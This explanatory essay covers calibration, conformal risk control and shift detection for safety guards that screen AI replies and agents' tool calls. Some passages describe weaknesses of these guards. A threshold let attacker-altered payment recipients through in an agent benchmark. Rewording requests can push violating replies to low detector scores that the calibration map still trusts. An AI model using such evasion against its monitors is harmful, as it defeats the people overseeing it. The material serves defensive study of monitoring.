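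Small samples make good calibration hard to verify, too. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, combines nine features by logistic regression and reports an ECE of 0.013. It had 300 training records, 60 of which were used for Platt scaling, and 128 test records. With ten bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated system would show an ECE of about 0.09 on 128 records by chance. An ECE as low as 0.013 on so few records would suggest that most scores were close to 0 or 1.

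### Labelling the high scores first

A team can find violations faster by labelling more of the replies with high scores. Suppose a million replies fall into two groups:

| Combined score | Replies | Violations | Replies labelled | Violations expected in the sample | Replies each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 80 | 10 |
| Low | 990,000 | 198 | 3,000 | 0.6 | 330 |

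This sample contains about 80 violations, while a random sample of 4,000 would contain about four. Its raw violation rate is 2%, twenty times the true rate, so the team has to weight each label by the number of replies it represents. The weighted estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of about 0.027 percentage points. A random sample would need almost 14,000 labels to match that.

Most of the remaining error comes from the low-score group, where each violation in the sample represents 330 in the traffic. Oversampling makes the high scores easy to calibrate, but showing that the low scores are safe still takes 3,000 clean replies.

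Computing the weights requires knowing the probability that each reply was chosen. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which uses the classifier Jev to extract facts from police crash reports, records that probability for every question about every report. Its only fitted component is a one-dimensional map from Jev's probabilities to human labels. Choosing cases by their labels, unlike choosing them by their scores, changes the frequency of violations at each score. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) contains about 60,000 records of agents' actions, each paired with a policy and labelled for whether the agent violated it. These are the whole-rule labels a combiner needs, but the set is balanced between violations and non-violations, so a map fitted to it needs the base-rate correction before use on real traffic.

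### What conformal risk control guarantees

Some teams need a reliable blocking rule more than a probability for each reply. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from labelled cases so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit α. For a company that releases replies with scores below a threshold, the loss can be 1 for a released violation and 0 for anything else. Let k be the number of violations among n labelled replies that a given threshold would release. The company picks the highest threshold for which

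(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the next reply is a released violation is then at most α. This holds for any detector, however badly calibrated, provided the labelled replies and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this probability is an average over both the next case and the random choice of labelled cases. This guarantee is weaker than 95% confidence about one particular threshold, so it needs fewer labels. With α = 0.001, 999 labelled replies can be enough if the threshold releases none of their violations.

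The limit α applies to the average loss over all replies, so a released reply can have a higher violation probability than α. Suppose the pharmacy labels 999 replies and sets α at 2.5%. It can release the replies whose two scores are both 0.2. These include about 20 violations, and (20 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 2.1%, which is below the limit. Yet each released reply has a 5.9% chance of being a violation. The average is lower because about two thirds of the replies are blocked and count as having no loss.

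A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate among a dangerous minority of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI agents' tool calls, where an attacker's text may change a payment's recipient or only the wording of an email. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields, so a 1% limit across all fields could permit violations in about 8% of targets. In one benchmark, a threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

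Setting a separate threshold for each type of field solves this if there are enough labels. With n labeled cases, the lowest possible limit is 1/(n + 1). Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credential fields, too few for a limit below about 4%.

A company may prefer to limit the violation rate among the replies it releases. Kotte shows how much it must then withhold. If a share μ of all replies are violations and the company wants a rate of at most α among those released, it has to withhold at least

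(μ − α)/(1 − α)

For the pharmacy, with μ = 0.5 and α = 0.059, the minimum share withheld is 47%. Only a perfect ranking reaches this minimum, and the pharmacy's detectors require withholding 66%. Closing the gap would take better separation of violations from non-violations rather than recalibration.

The basic theorem requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss on any case. This requirement can fail if blocking also does harm, such as leaving a question about an overdose unanswered. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an existing fix that replaces each case's loss with the largest loss at the current threshold or any more cautious one. The fix keeps the guarantee but makes the chosen threshold more cautious.

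### Conformal methods in recent guards

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limited false alarms in email screening. They compared each new email's score with the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails and calculated

p-value = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (2,000 + 1)

A filter that flags emails with p-values of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of legitimate emails on average. Bista and colleagues stress that the p-value is not the probability of phishing. When they used Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, the method flagged 87.5% of phishing and spam emails and 0.8% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if 1% of incoming emails were phishing or spam, about half of the flagged emails would be legitimate.

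Temperature scaling and other recalibration methods flagged 4.0% of legitimate email in the same test, four times the target. Claude had returned only 11 distinct scores, and recalibration left the threshold between the same two. The threshold was chosen using 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the overshoot. The handling of tied scores probably does. If so, a plain threshold that treated ties cautiously might have worked about as well. With GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct scores, meeting the guarantee left recall at only 56.4%.

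*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses the same kind of statistics to bound the risk of text that a language model writes under a guard's supervision. The model drafts one claim at a time and rewrites any that the guard scores as unsafe. The paper defines risk as 1 minus the guard's own probability of "safe", so a violation that the guard confidently misses adds almost nothing to it. Bounding actual violations would require human labels.

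*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies risk control to a choice between actions. The system narrows the options, and a more cautious model or a person chooses from those that remain.

### When the fitted map stops working

A map fitted to one detector's scores doesn't transfer to its replacement. Bista and colleagues require a fresh calibration set after every change to the scorer. A company that has kept its labelled replies may be able to run the new detector on them instead of collecting new ones, as long as they still resemble current traffic and the new detector wasn't trained on them.

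A new rule can make existing labels wrong. If the company extends the dose rule to forbid doses to children, replies already marked as violations remain violations, but reviewers have to reread the ones they had marked as compliant.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when violations are rare. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless replies as violations, 3,000 harmless replies will produce about 15 false violations, so even a sample with no violations will appear to have some. Reviewing the marked replies a second time corrects most of these errors with little work. Missed violations are harder to correct because they are among the thousands of replies that reviewers passed. If reviewers miss a fifth of violations, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

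Changes in traffic can also raise error rates. Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of legitimate cases shifts by ε in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), their method's false-positive rate can rise from α to as much as α + ε. A shift of 0.05 could therefore raise a 1% false-positive rate to 6%. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers.

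A monitor can detect such changes without labels by comparing recent scores with older ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this on four classifiers and detected 86.8% of shifts, on average about 40 prompts after they began. Most of the shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is easier to detect than a gradual change in wording. Repairing the calibration was harder. The usual method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new traffic, but for three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old cases from new ones perfectly. Every weight therefore fell to its minimum, and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal data to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped on the one type of shift where Leong measured the result.

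Deliberate attacks break the method more completely. Among the pharmacy's ordinary replies, 5.9% of those with two scores of 0.2 are violations. If someone rewords requests until a violating reply gets those scores, all of the replies selected this way are violations, but the fitted map still returns 0.059. Composing the scores by formula has the same weakness, because the failure is in the detectors.

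### When nobody can read the traffic

Privacy agreements sometimes forbid a company's staff to read users' messages, so nobody can label them. Many commercial guards also return only a verdict, not a score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct, given the text and the verdict. If the guard answers "violation", the violation probability is that estimate. If it answers "safe", the violation probability is 1 minus the estimate.

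They tested the idea on three open guards and 13 datasets, each time training on 12 datasets and testing on the remaining one. The guards were right in 58% to 69% of cases. In 84% of cases, GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether the weakest guard was right, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. The gains were smaller for the better guards.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated, however. The lowest ECE was 0.206 among the models that gave probabilities, and GPT-5.4 returned only verdicts. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. The best model for each guard could accept the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a stronger system. Faulkner and colleagues recommend CorrectGuard for this kind of sorting and not for estimating a guard's accuracy on live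 traffic.

Stricter privacy rules forbid even other models from reading the text. A version that used only noisy numerical representations of each message could accept fewer than 2% of verdicts from two of the guards at the same error rate.

### A new rule on its first day

Composing separate detectors has one clear advantage over a fitted map, which is that it can handle a rule without labeled examples. A company with detectors for doses, referrals and children can write a new formula from those conditions and immediately calculate a product or an interval. A map fitted to violations of the old rule gives no probability for the new one. But the product still assumes independence, and the interval may be wide.

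Another option is a guard that reads the rules as text. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) argues that guards trained on fixed categories store the category definitions in their parameters and struggle with risks that span several categories or fall outside them. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a policy and a record of an interaction, writes a short analysis and lists the broken rules. It can therefore accept a new rule without retraining, but its output contains no probabilities, and any score taken from such a guard would need calibrating for the new rule.

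The company can start with the composed score and correct it as labels arrive. Platt scaling of the composed score fits only one weight and one constant, so by the rule of thumb ten or twenty violations are enough for a first correction. With a few hundred violations, the company can fit all the detectors' scores together and check on held-out replies whether this distinguishes violations better than the composed score does.
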